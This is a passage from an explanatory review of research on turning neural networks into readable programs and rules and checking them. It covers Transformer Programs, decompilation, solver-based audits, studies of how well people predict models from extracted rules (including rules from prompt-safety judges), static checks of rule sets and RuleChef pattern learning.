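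On five of seven small tasks, the best programs got more than 99% of the output tokens right. Friedman and colleagues also trained a program to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, and it reached an F1 of 76.1%, compared with 70.5% for a standard transformer. Part of its code raises a word's score as a place name when the word before it is "at" or "In".

Readable code may still work in strange ways. One sorting program of about 300 lines gets over 99% of tokens right, and one of its heads looks for a 1 when filling the first two positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. If it finds a 1, the answer "1" gets a higher score at the start of the list, which is a good guess but not a way of sorting. The best programs for the seven tasks had between 324 and 9,975 lines, and automatic clean-up reduced them to between 160 and 892.

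Transformer Programs also scale badly. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the length of the inputs and the number of symbols to 16, the programs fell more than 50 points behind standard transformers on the hardest task. Training seems to be the main cause, since people can write correct programs for many of these tasks by hand. For example, a program can reverse a text by finding its length, subtracting the current position and copying the token at the resulting position. Friedman and colleagues set a network's matching rules and variable choices to follow this method and trained only the rest. The network got 99.9% of tokens right in two runs and 80.8% in a third, compared with about 24% from a random start. When they left one of the four attention settings random at a time, accuracy stayed below 45% in three of the four cases.

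*Weights to Code* (2026) continues this line of work with a restricted network called the Discrete Transformer. A looser approach is to train transformers with most of their weights at zero, which gives small circuits instead of printed programs.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues start from unrestricted transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and one to four layers. Each learns a single task, such as finding the most frequent letter in a string or tracking which brackets may come next.

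The method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a custom dialect of RASP. The program starts with two variables, the token and the position at each place in the text. An attention head can compare these in four ways (token with token, token with position and so on), and each comparison becomes a "select" line, which gives the strength of attention between any two places. "Aggregate" lines collect information according to those strengths, and "project" lines turn the results into scores for the possible outputs. Every later layer does the same with all the variables from earlier layers, so a network with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines of code, while one with four layers and four heads becomes 16,201,616.

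The next step is to shorten the program using causal tests. Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection in the network. Closing a gate replaces the information passing through that connection with a constant. A training procedure then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the outputs close to the original. If closing a gate makes almost no difference, the program doesn't need the lines for that connection. The procedure starts with large groups of lines and then moves to smaller ones, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

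They then try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with named operations from a library, such as "attend to places with the same token". This worked for about a third of the "select" lines. Both networks above learned to find the most frequent letter, and their programs shrank to the same three lines, which count how often each letter occurs and use the counts as scores.

A program succeeds if it meets the 90% match threshold mentioned earlier. It matches the network on an input only if the two agree at every position of the answer, which is stricter than comparing single tokens. On random samples, Huang and colleagues found that their successful programs matched the networks on about 95% of inputs on average.

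Whether decompilation works depends largely on whether the network has learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network still worked on the longer inputs, and they could decompile these networks but not those for the other three tasks. They also trained networks on 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). They could decompile nine of the 14 networks that worked on longer inputs, and none of the three that didn't.

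The failures to decompile aren't only due to erratic answers on long inputs. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but bad on long ones, and tried to find programs that matched them on short inputs alone. This worked for three of the six. Those three programs stopped matching the networks on longer inputs, so they can't explain what goes wrong there.

This result makes the method less useful for correcting a network's mistakes, because the networks with the most mistakes are mostly the ones it can't translate. Huang and colleagues think such networks probably contain no short program to extract, so they don't consider this a failure of the method. They also think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though parts of one might be.

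### Right tokens, wrong answers

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke audited Transformer Programs in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (October 2026). They trained 2,160 networks, using five random starts for each combination of nine tasks and 48 network sizes. Earlier studies had scored such programs by token accuracy, the share of output tokens that are right. Because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong, Lee and colleagues also measured how often the whole answer was right.

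Accuracy on whole answers can be much lower than accuracy on single tokens. If each token is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, an answer of five tokens is right only $0.9^5$ ≈ 59% of the time. The table gives the results for the best network on each task, in per cent, before and after Lee and colleagues tried to improve the training. In "double histogram", the network counts how many different values occur as often as the current one. In "frequency ranking", it lists the values from most to least common, with ties in order of first appearance. In the bracket tasks, it judges at every point whether the brackets so far are balanced. The hints in the last task are letters that mark the place of each digit.

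| Task | Tokens right, before | Whole answers right, before | Whole answers right, after | Wrong answer found after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram (counting) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | Yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | Yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | Yes |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 | No |
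| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | Yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | Yes |

Addition had the lowest score. The program got 75.12% of the tokens right but only 2.73% of the sums. Part of the gap exists because the scoring method that Lee and colleagues inherited gives credit for correct filler symbols, which occupy the unused places at the end of answers in addition and frequency ranking.

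### What is lost when the choices become discrete

While the temperature is high, the network works with mixtures, and a solution that depends on them may fail when the program must use a single choice. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an addition network got 90.50% of sums right after 71 passes through the training data, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right. The scoring can't explain the drop, because the program's score ignores the filler and so requires fewer correct tokens.

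Letting the network sharpen its choices gradually worked better, but accuracy still dropped a lot. After 500 passes, the same network got 56.12% of sums right, 34 percentage points below its peak. On the double histogram task, five networks with different random starts all exceeded 99.89% accuracy while their choices were soft, but the five final programs scored 32.01%, 92.10%, 77.28%, 96.90% and 100%. The printed code exactly matches the final network, but it may perform much worse than the network did earlier in training.

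### Searching for a wrong answer

Besides testing on samples, Lee and colleagues used an existing tool that translates a Transformer Program into logical conditions and passes them to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The conditions describe the network's operations, the allowed symbols and the input length, and one more requires the answer to be wrong. If Z3 finds an input that meets them all, Lee and colleagues run the Python program on it and count an error only if the program answers wrongly. If it answers correctly, the tool excludes that input and searches again, up to twenty times.

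If the solver proves that no such input exists, the program is right on every input of that length, assuming the translation into logic is correct. If the solver runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

The solver found an error in a histogram program with a perfect test score. The task is to replace each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. For a list of seven 4s the program should output seven 7s, but it outputs 6 every time. The relevant code is easy to follow:

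```
elif q_token in {"4"}:
    return k_token == "4"
```

At a position that holds a 4, the head selects every position with a 4, and the next lines correctly count seven of them. The error comes at the last step, in the classifier, which is a table with one column of numbers for each possible answer. The table only has columns for 1 to 6, so the program cannot output 7.

The labels come from the training examples, none of which contained seven copies of one value. The lists have one to seven values drawn from six symbols, which makes $6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^7 = 335{,}922$ possible inputs. Only six of these consist of seven identical values, so a random training set of 20,000 will probably include none of them.

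Lee and colleagues then ran another network of the same size, with a different random start, on all 335,922 inputs. It got 42 wrong. These were the six lists with seven identical values and 36 of the 216 lists in which some value occurs exactly six times. A random test of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time, so a perfect score on such a test is weak evidence that a program is correct.

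### Repair through the training data

Lee and colleagues changed the training examples and retrained the whole network instead of editing the code. In the new training data, 45% of the examples had a high count by design, and in 60% of those all the values were identical. This gave the classifier its missing label and many more examples of six. They trained the network from five random starts, and all five versions answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

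The retrained program that Lee and colleagues traced still counts the seven 4s. A second operation sums these counts over all seven positions, giving 49. The first count favours the answer 6, but the sum favours 7 much more strongly, and 7 wins by 67.8 points to 54.4. The original programs also had both operations.

Reading the code explained why the answer was 6, but the repair may not have required it. All 42 failing inputs had six or seven copies of one value, and anyone who saw them would have thought of adding such examples to the training data. For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues chose the new training examples by analyzing the errors and read the code only afterwards. So the audit doesn't show how much reading the program helped beyond looking at the failing inputs.

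The same kind of repair made sorting worse. The original sorting program also had a perfect test score, but it turned six 3s into one 1 and five 3s. Networks with ordinary training got an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible inputs wrong. Training on more lists with repeated values fixed the lists of six identical values but raised the average number of errors to 47.8, and two variants of the recipe raised it to 101.4 and 229.8. Errors probably increased because the repeated difficult examples left less room for varied ones. About 30 retraining runs produced one network without errors, which is the one in the table.

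The largest gains came in addition. Lee and colleagues first corrected the code that generated the examples, which had, among other things, limited the second number to a single digit. The 2.73% baseline already includes this correction. They then trained the network on more sums of two two-digit numbers, which raised the share of correct sums to 58.48%. That step also used more examples and bigger variables, so the gain can't be attributed to the change in the mix of sums alone. A larger network with a different training time reached 76.30%. The final program still computes 19 + 22 as 31.

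### Editing the label table by hand

Lee and colleagues did not try adding a column for "seven" to the classifier, but their figures show roughly what that could achieve.

Such a column needs numbers as well as a name. Suppose that the classifier used nothing but the count *n*, and that the score for label *c* was

$$2cn - c^2 = n^2 - (n-c)^2$$

For a count of *c*, the score 2*nc* − *n*² is highest for the label *n* = *c*, so the program would always give the right label. The column for "seven" would need a weight of 14 on the count and a constant of −49. For a count of seven, label 7 would score 49 and label 6 would score 48. For a count of six, label 7 would score 35 and label 6 would score 36. The learned classifier also adds scores for other variables, and the new column would have to work with all of them. If its scores were too high, the program would answer "seven" where "five" or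 "six" is right.

Adding a column to the classifier, even a perfect one, would fix only six of the 42 errors in the network that Lee and colleagues checked on every input. In the other 36 cases the right answer is 6, a label the classifier already has. A new column doesn't change the scores of the existing labels, so another label would still score higher than 6 on those inputs. Fixing them would require changing the existing weights, which also affect the 335,880 inputs that the network gets right.

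Still, few cases would suit hand editing better. The table that the Python program reads contains the network's own classifier weights, so any edit to it could also be made in the network. After each attempt, the editor could run all 335,922 inputs and see exactly which answers had changed. It might well be possible to find weights that get every answer right, but nobody has reported doing so.

### A correct count and a wrong ranking

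The frequency-ranking program is much harder to repair by hand. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, because 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once. The original program answers 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced why it puts 4 in second place. One head correctly counts four 4s. Without this head, 3 would beat 4 by 15.894 points to 15.797. The classifier multiplies the head's count by a weight for each possible answer, which subtracts 8.584 points from 3 but only 1.445 from 4, so 4 wins by 14.353 to 7.310.

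Raising the weight that penalises answer 3 from about −2.15 to −0.38 per counted item would correct the second place for this list. But the same head also supplies the same count of four at the first place, where 4 is the correct answer, so the edit would add about 7 points to the score of 3 there too. It would have similar effects on other lists that contain 4s.

Lee and colleagues retrained with a larger network, more examples and many more lists with ties, but this didn't solve the problem either. For the same input, the new program answers 4, 1, 1. A head again counts correctly, this time the two 3s, but the classifier's weights again turn the count into a wrong answer. The share of correct answers rose from 16.45% to 57.60%, but the second figure comes from a test with more ties, run before the network's choices had become discrete, so the final program could be less accurate.

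Both ranking programs have 96 components and more than 2,000 lines of code. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors but could not work out either program's complete method. They also wrote a correct ranking program by hand to see what the task requires. The handwritten program needs only two layers, but its final lookup table grows roughly as $N^V$, where *N* is the length of the list and *V* is the number of different values.

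### Repairing faulty programs by training

Silva, Thorén and Monperrus (2025), in *Gradient-Based Program Repair*, go in the opposite direction. They compile a faulty program into a transformer, then train the transformer until it gives the right answers. The programs are written in RASP, and the Tracr compiler sets the weights so that, before training, the transformer does exactly what the program does, including its mistakes.

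To get enough faulty programs, they made random changes to six correct ones. In the histogram program, one change replaces "equal" with "greater than or equal". For the list a, c, d, b, a, d, the changed program outputs 6, 3, 2, 4, 6, 2 instead of 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2. They produced 1,466 faulty programs, half of which got 2% or less of their test inputs right. Each came with 50,000 examples of inputs and correct outputs, of which 40,000 were for training.

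For five of the six original programs, training repaired most of the faulty versions. The exception was again the program that ranks values by frequency, whose faulty versions improved but mostly did not become fully correct. Silva and colleagues suggest that the training may get stuck, or that the repair may need a different network structure. Training can change only the weights, so it can't add an attention head that the compiled program lacks.

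They also compared training with two ways of searching for a corrected program text. One tries every single change, then every pair of changes, and so on. The other keeps the most promising programs and varies them. The table gives the percentage of faulty programs that each method repaired, where a repaired program has at least 99% accuracy on held-out inputs. It covers 1,135 programs and leaves out one of the six types, which had too few distinct examples.

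| Faults in the program | Training the network | Trying every change | Varying the best programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 100.0 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 53.7 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 47.0 | 42.3 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 36.9 | 35.8 |
| 5 | 43.0 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| All | 52.5 | 60.8 | 59.5 |

Searching for changes to the text works better than training when there are one or two faults. With four or five, training works better because the number of combinations to search grows quickly with the number of faults. The comparison somewhat favours the searches, since they use the same kinds of changes that created the faults. With fewer than 5,000 examples, training did worse than the searches regardless of the number of faults.

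Repairing the network by training changes its weights but not its RASP program, which still contains "greater than or equal". Silva and colleagues regard turning the repaired weights back into readable code as an unsolved problem. Someone who can see which line is wrong can correct it and compile the program again. Training is useful when people have examples of the right answers but don't know which rule to change.

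### Why exhaustive checking stops at small inputs

With *V* symbols and lists of up to *N* items, the number of possible inputs is

$$V + V^2 + \dots + V^N$$

With six symbols, there are 335,922 possible inputs when the longest list has seven items and more than four quadrillion when it has twenty. Checking the larger set at a million inputs per second would take well over a century. Real text has far more possible inputs. The text classifiers that Friedman and colleagues trained accept up to 64 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows about $10^{256}$ inputs.

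A solver can in principle avoid this growth by reasoning about many inputs together, but it did not help much in the audit. For the double histogram program, the solver took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on lists of six values. For lists of seven, it had not finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 such lists. They found no errors, but the network's training data also included lists of eight values, which they did not check.

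A proof for short lists doesn't cover longer ones. Finding an error is often easier than proving there are none. The solver found wrong answers for bracket strings of 15 symbols, a length at which it could not have proved a program correct.

Checking whether rules are correct on every input also requires an exact definition of the right answer. Counting, sorting and addition have one, but sarcasm and toxicity don't. With unlimited time, a computer could compare rules for spotting sarcastic headlines with the source model on every possible headline. This would measure the rules' fidelity exactly, but it wouldn't show which was right when the rules and the model disagreed.

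## Whether people can understand the rules and spot the bad ones

When the right answer has no exact definition, as with harmful or sarcastic texts, someone has to read the rules and decide whether they make sense. Few experiments have tested how well people do this, and most were small. In one, people who had read rules extracted from a language model predicted the model's answers correctly 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. People also seem to be bad at finding certain faults in long lists of rules by reading them, although a computer can find these faults easily.

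### Rules from a model that screens prompts

Companies increasingly use large language models (LLMs) to assess text, for example to screen out harmful requests to a chatbot. Researchers call a model used this way an "LLM-as-a-judge". Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, 2025) extracted rules from two such judges, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard, which label prompts as harmful or harmless.

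Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains one label at a time. One of their examples is the prompt "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which the judge wrongly labelled as harmful. Since many judges output only a label, CLoVE has a separate language model list concepts that support each possible label. It then runs LIME, an older method that estimates how much each word contributed to the label. Here LIME picked "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. Finally, a language model discards every concept that these words don't support. The rest form a rule:

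*harmful* BECAUSE *cutting off heads, distressing imagery* DESPITE *culinary context, genuine inquiry*

This check ties each concept to words that influenced the judge. It doesn't test whether the judge itself represents anything like "distressing imagery", which the other model suggested.

The second algorithm, GloVE, merges many of these small rules into one policy. It puts all the concepts in a graph, grouped by the label they support, and links those that appeared on opposite sides of the same rule. It then repeatedly picks a cluster of similar concepts and asks a language model to propose names for it. FactReasoner, a tool that estimates how likely one statement is to follow from another, selects the name that follows from the most concepts in the cluster. GloVE replaces those concepts with the new name and keeps their links. To give an invented example, "stabbing" and "shooting" might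 become "violence".

The final rules have the form "harmful IF *u* DESPITE $v_1, \dots, v_L$". Such a rule applies only if the prompt contains *u* and at least one of the concepts after DESPITE. For example, "harmful IF weapon making DESPITE video game context" would cover a question about building a weapon in Minecraft but not a plain request to build a weapon, which would need a separate rule. Many readers would probably expect the rule to cover the plain request too.

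Across seven datasets, the GloVE rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of prompts. The rules from GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from individual words, agreed on 22% to 71%. Agreement with Llama Guard was 57% to 97% for GloVE and 61% to 99% for GELPE, which scored higher on five of the seven datasets. Agreement was highest on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, but these consist of harmful requests, so a single rule that labelled everything harmful would probably do about as well. On another dataset, GELPE agreed with Llama Guard 63% of the time but had an F1 of only 8%, which suggests that it almost always gave the more common answer.

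### Eighteen people predict the judge

A simulation test measures whether people understand a model by having them predict its answers. Gajcin and colleagues recruited 18 people from their own organisation and split them into two groups, one given the GloVE rules and the other the GELPE rules. Each participant saw ten prompts from XSTest, a dataset that tests whether models treat harmless prompts as dangerous, and predicted whether the judge would label them harmful.

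The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 90 predictions per group, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so neither group was clearly better than chance. The GloVE group rated its rules higher on every measure of satisfaction, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (p = 0.04). Since the researchers compared several ratings, that result could easily be a coincidence.

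The study had no group without rules, so it can't show whether reading the rules helped. Participants could have ignored them and relied on their own sense of what is harmful.

The rules also limited the score. On XSTest, the GloVE rules matched Granite Guardian 74% of the time and Llama Guard 60% of the time, so someone who applied them perfectly would match the judge only that often. A participant who scored 60% may have misunderstood the rules, or may have understood them and been misled by their errors. Asking participants what the rules predict, as well as what the judge predicts, would distinguish these two cases. Gajcin and colleagues do report that participants struggled to understand the rules, and they see this as a trade-off between fidelity and readability.

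### When a written explanation helps

Other simulation tests used explanations that are not executable rules, but participants still had to apply a general statement to a new case. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes/no questions with answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of each question. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's own explanation of its first answer.

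The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If extracted rules have the same effect, reviewers will greatly overestimate how well they understand a model.

The volunteers also wrote down their reasoning. They did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. For example, one participant read that only eligible students get free or cheaper school lunches and concluded that few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer, and this detail led some participants to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. Rules have an advantage here because they consist of criteria, but people still have to recognise when a criterion applies.

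*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reading descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses helps people anticipate its failures. Twenty participants looked at 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, for each. They then read the descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). Some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice, because no group repeated them without reading the descriptions.

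The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but it fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think participants matched these questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A description can therefore be easy to understand and still make readers' predictions worse. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. An earlier pilot with paid online workers failed, partly because some gave nonsensical reasons.

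The largest of these studies, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people often fail to understand even correct explanations. In it, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. The graphs were artificial, so participants couldn't rely on common sense. A heatmap highlighted the part of each graph that supposedly decided the class. Depending on the group, the highlighted part overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that actually did.

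Participants predicted less accurately when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Although heatmaps are not rules and overlap is not the same as fidelity, these results are a reason to distrust satisfaction ratings like those in the GloVE study.

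### Language models as substitute readers

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, researchers often use language models in place of volunteers. The models benefit more from explanations than people do. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger language model and about 30 for a weaker one, compared with two points for the volunteers. The models were tested on a larger set of questions and explanations, however. On the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time.

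*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) gives one reason, which is that the substitutes often ignore the explanation and solve the task themselves. In one test, the explained model was designed to mislabel half of a set of film reviews, so a reader who always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time. Every substitute matched the model 45% to 53% of the time, and its predictions mostly followed the correct labels. Many predictions also stayed the same when the substitutes received no explanation.

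Language models may be better suited to the narrower job of deciding whether a text fits a description. *RouterInterp* (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that sends each token to some of its many subnetworks, called experts. An automatic method described what 25 of these experts specialise in. Two people and a language model then judged whether 150 texts fit the descriptions, and the language model agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with each other. This supports using language models to apply a rule's condition, but not using them to measure whether people would understand the rule.

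### Fifty rules and three reviewers

Reviewers can also judge whether a rule is right without making predictions. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) did this in *From Confusion to Clarity* with rules that help a language model tell similar labels apart, such as "Women's Western Wear" and "Women's Ethnic Wear" in a shop's catalogue. They recorded which pairs of labels the classifier mixed up. They then had a language model identify what in each misclassified product's text pointed to the correct label, and condense these observations into one rule per pair. The rules come partly from the model's behaviour and partly from the correct labels, so they describe how the labels should differ rather than how the classifier decides.

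This produced 455 rules for products from Flipkart, an Indian online shop. The three researchers each reviewed a random sample of 50. They saw each rule with its two labels, up to five example products for each label, and up to three products misclassified in each direction, with the language model's observations. They rejected a rule if it was incorrect, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful, and on average they accepted 87.3%.

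That leaves 19 rejections, which could apply to as few as seven rules, if the reviewers mostly agreed, or to as many as 19. If the same rate holds for the whole set, a typical reviewer would reject about 58 of the 455 rules.

The acceptance rate probably overstates how many rules are correct. The three reviewers had designed the system, and they are not described as experts on the shop's categories. They also saw some of the same kind of misclassified products that the language model had used to write the rule, and a rule that overgeneralises from a few products looks right beside those products. Nobody planted wrong rules in the sample, so the review can't show how many bad rules the reviewers would have accepted. The rules raised the classifier's average F1 across the most detailed labels from 74.2% to 76.7%, but some of them could still have been harmful. Gupta and colleagues recommend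 approval by domain experts where errors have serious consequences.

Approving the full set of rules requires reading roughly 40,000 words, at an average of about 90 words per rule.

### Four kinds of fault

Some faults are easier to find by comparing rules than by reading them one at a time. Take an invented spam filter that goes through its rules in order and stops at the first match:

1. If the message contains "prize", label it spam.
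2. If the message contains "prize" and "lecture", label it not spam.

The second rule is unreachable, because the first one catches every message that could match it. If the filter applied all matching rules at once, the two would contradict each other on an invitation to a Nobel Prize lecture. The filter also has a missing case, since no rule covers messages without the word "prize". The first rule has the wrong meaning, because many honest messages mention prizes.

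A static check is a program that examines rules without running them on examples. It can find contradictions and unreachable rules by comparing conditions, and it can find uncovered inputs if someone has defined which inputs are possible. It can't detect that a rule's meaning is wrong, because the error doesn't show in the rule's form.

In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) compared static checks with reviews by language models. They planted one fault in each set of rules, piece of code or prompt, and varied the number of rules. The static checks found every structural fault at every size. The table shows what the language models found. The result for wrong meanings comes from a separate pilot study.

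| Fault | Static check | Review by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory rules | Can find it | Almost always found |
| Unreachable rule | Can find it | 2 or 3 of 10, in code or prompts with 64 rules |
| Missing rule | Only if the possible inputs are defined | 3 of 10 in sets of 64 rules, none in code or prompts |
| Wrong meaning | Can't find it | 29 of 30 |

The pattern probably arises because a contradiction consists of two visible statements that clash, while an unreachable rule looks fine on its own and a missing rule leaves nothing to look at. In the pilot, a language model compared changed decisions with the stated reason for the change. The texts were short and the faults were plain, so 29 of 30 is probably close to the best case. All the reviewers were language models, and people might do better or worse. Handschuh and colleagues tested a rule language they had developed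 themselves, and they used artificial examples.

Many rules that sound sensible can fail. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a company's written policies into rules that control what an AI agent may do. Without static checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for a retailer could never work. Some required information that the blocked action doesn't take as input. Others created a deadlock, as would a rule that blocked every action until the agent had confirmed the customer's identity, including the action that confirms it. One rule for the retailer deadlocked every conversation. With all the checks on, no such rules remained.

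With *n* rules there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to compare, which is 2,016 for 64 rules and 103,285 for 455. Comparing every pair can still miss a rule that never applies. If one rule covers amounts up to 500 francs and another covers amounts above 500, a third rule about amounts can never apply, although neither of the others blocks it alone. A computer can check such combinations quickly, but a person reading rule by rule will probably overlook them. Short rule sets avoid this problem, but they can still contain misleading names, such as J-Miner's variable "amazing".

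Static checks need conditions with an exact meaning, such as text patterns, numbers or code. They can't determine whether "distressing imagery" overlaps with "violent language", or whether two 90-word paragraphs about clothing contradict each other. The rules closest to ordinary language are therefore the hardest to check by machine, and people or language models have to review them. Test cases help with any rule, but a faulty rule can pass them all, as the histogram program did.

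## What hand corrections to rules have gained

Finding a bad rule helps only if someone can correct it without making other answers worse. Researchers have tested such corrections in a few small trials, with very different results. In one, a single sentence of feedback raised the F1 for one type of information from 5.7% to 35.6%. In another, people spent half an hour selecting and editing rules, and their versions did worse than the original set.

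### How RuleChef writes and filters its patterns

The big gain comes from RuleChef, the system in which a language model writes text patterns. Kovács and colleagues tested it on European Court of Human Rights decisions in which annotators had marked all personal information, which falls into eight types. Codes (such as case numbers and phone numbers), dates and quantities mostly follow a fixed form. Persons, organisations, places, demographic attributes (such as nationality or profession) and a miscellaneous type depend more on meaning.

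Kovács and colleagues cut the decisions into passages of up to 600 characters and used 1,000 passages for learning and 600 for testing. RuleChef sets aside a fifth of the learning passages as a development set and shows the language model, Kimi-K2.6, examples from the rest. The model writes a set of patterns. RuleChef rejects patterns that don't run or that match almost any text, applies the others, and sorts their failures into missed items, false matches and wrong types. It then sends the model the number of failures of each kind with a few examples, such as "nos. 6210/73 and 6877/75" for a group of 84 missed codes. The model can change, add or delete rules. RuleChef keeps the new version only if F1 on the development set doesn't fall or precision rises. RuleChef follows the same steps when it learns from an existing model's answers.

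The check on the development set matters a great deal, as the F1 scores (in per cent) in the table show. The "coordinator" is a language model that reviews the results after each round, criticises individual rules and merges redundant ones.

| How RuleChef made the rules | Types with a fixed form | Types that depend on meaning | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request to the model | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
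| With later changes, unchecked | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| With later changes, checked | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| With checks and a coordinator, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| With checks and a coordinator, 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

Without the check, the model's corrections lowered the score for codes, dates and quantities by 11 points, probably because the new patterns matched little beyond the failures it had just seen. With the check, the corrections raised the score by 9 points. Each row comes from a single run, and repeated runs differ by about 3 points, so the smaller differences between the last three rows may be due to chance.

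### Discounting rules with few matches

Sometimes two rules match the same piece of text and disagree about its type. RuleChef then follows the rule with the higher priority, a number stored with each rule. If the priorities are equal, it follows the rule with the higher precision on the development set. But a rule that was right twice out of two has a precision of 100%, which says little about how it will do on the next hundred matches. RuleChef therefore replaces the precision with a cautious estimate, the Wilson lower bound:

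$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the share of matches that were right, *n* is the number of matches, and *z* sets the degree of caution, usually 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. A rule that was right on two matches out of two scores (1 + 0.96 − 0.96)/2.92, or about 0.34. A rule that was right on 95 out of 100 scores (0.95 + 0.019 − 0.047)/1.038, or about 0.89. The second rule scores higher because it has more evidence, even though its raw precision is lower.

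The quantity rule in the court decisions was a two-out-of-two rule. It also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, which look like fractions. The development set contained no example of this mistake, and the discount could not prevent it because the discount only matters when rules conflict, so someone had to notice it. The case-number rule expects "no." before the number, so the quantity rule probably had no competitor for a bare "1432/03".

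### Three sentences of feedback

Kovács and colleagues inspected the rules and chose three to correct: the quantity rule, a code rule that missed case numbers without "no.", and a rule for people's initials that also matched ordinary abbreviations. They wrote one sentence of feedback on each, such as "Never match number/number patterns like '1432/03'—those are case numbers, not quantities" for the quantity rule. RuleChef passed the feedback to the language model, which revised the rules in one round that took two model calls and 92 seconds.

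| Type of information | Feedback? | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Persons | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic attributes | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

Only the gain for quantities is clearly larger than the 3-point difference between repeated runs. The score for demographic attributes fell by 2.7 points, although nobody had asked for a change there. One possible reason is that the model receives the whole rule set and may alter any part of it, whereas a person editing one pattern by hand leaves the others unchanged.

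A single exclusion can raise F1 this much when a rule makes the same mistake over and over. Suppose the test passages contain 19 quantities, and the rule finds 4 of them but also matches 115 case numbers (invented numbers). With 4 correct matches, 115 false matches and 15 misses, F1 is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 4}{2 \cdot 4 + 115 + 15} \approx 5.8\%$$

Removing the 115 false matches raises the score to 8/23, or about 34.8%, although the rule finds no more quantities than before. The corrected score was still the lowest of the five in the real trial, too.

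The quantity rule's fault was easy to correct because a text pattern can exclude a slash between two numbers. The initials rule's fault depended on meaning, since "J.K." and "U.K." have the same form but only "J.K." is likely to be a person. This may be why the feedback on persons gained just 0.6 points. But the initials rule also had only 17 matches on the development set, compared with 69 for the rule that finds names after titles such as "Mr", so even a perfect correction might have changed the score for persons only slightly. A single trial with three corrections can't separate these two explanations.

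The people who wrote the feedback had also built the system, and they stopped after one round. The trial shows that a language model can turn a correct diagnosis into a better pattern, but not how often an outsider would find the fault, or whether more rounds would keep improving the rules or start to undo earlier corrections.

### Corrected rules or another model

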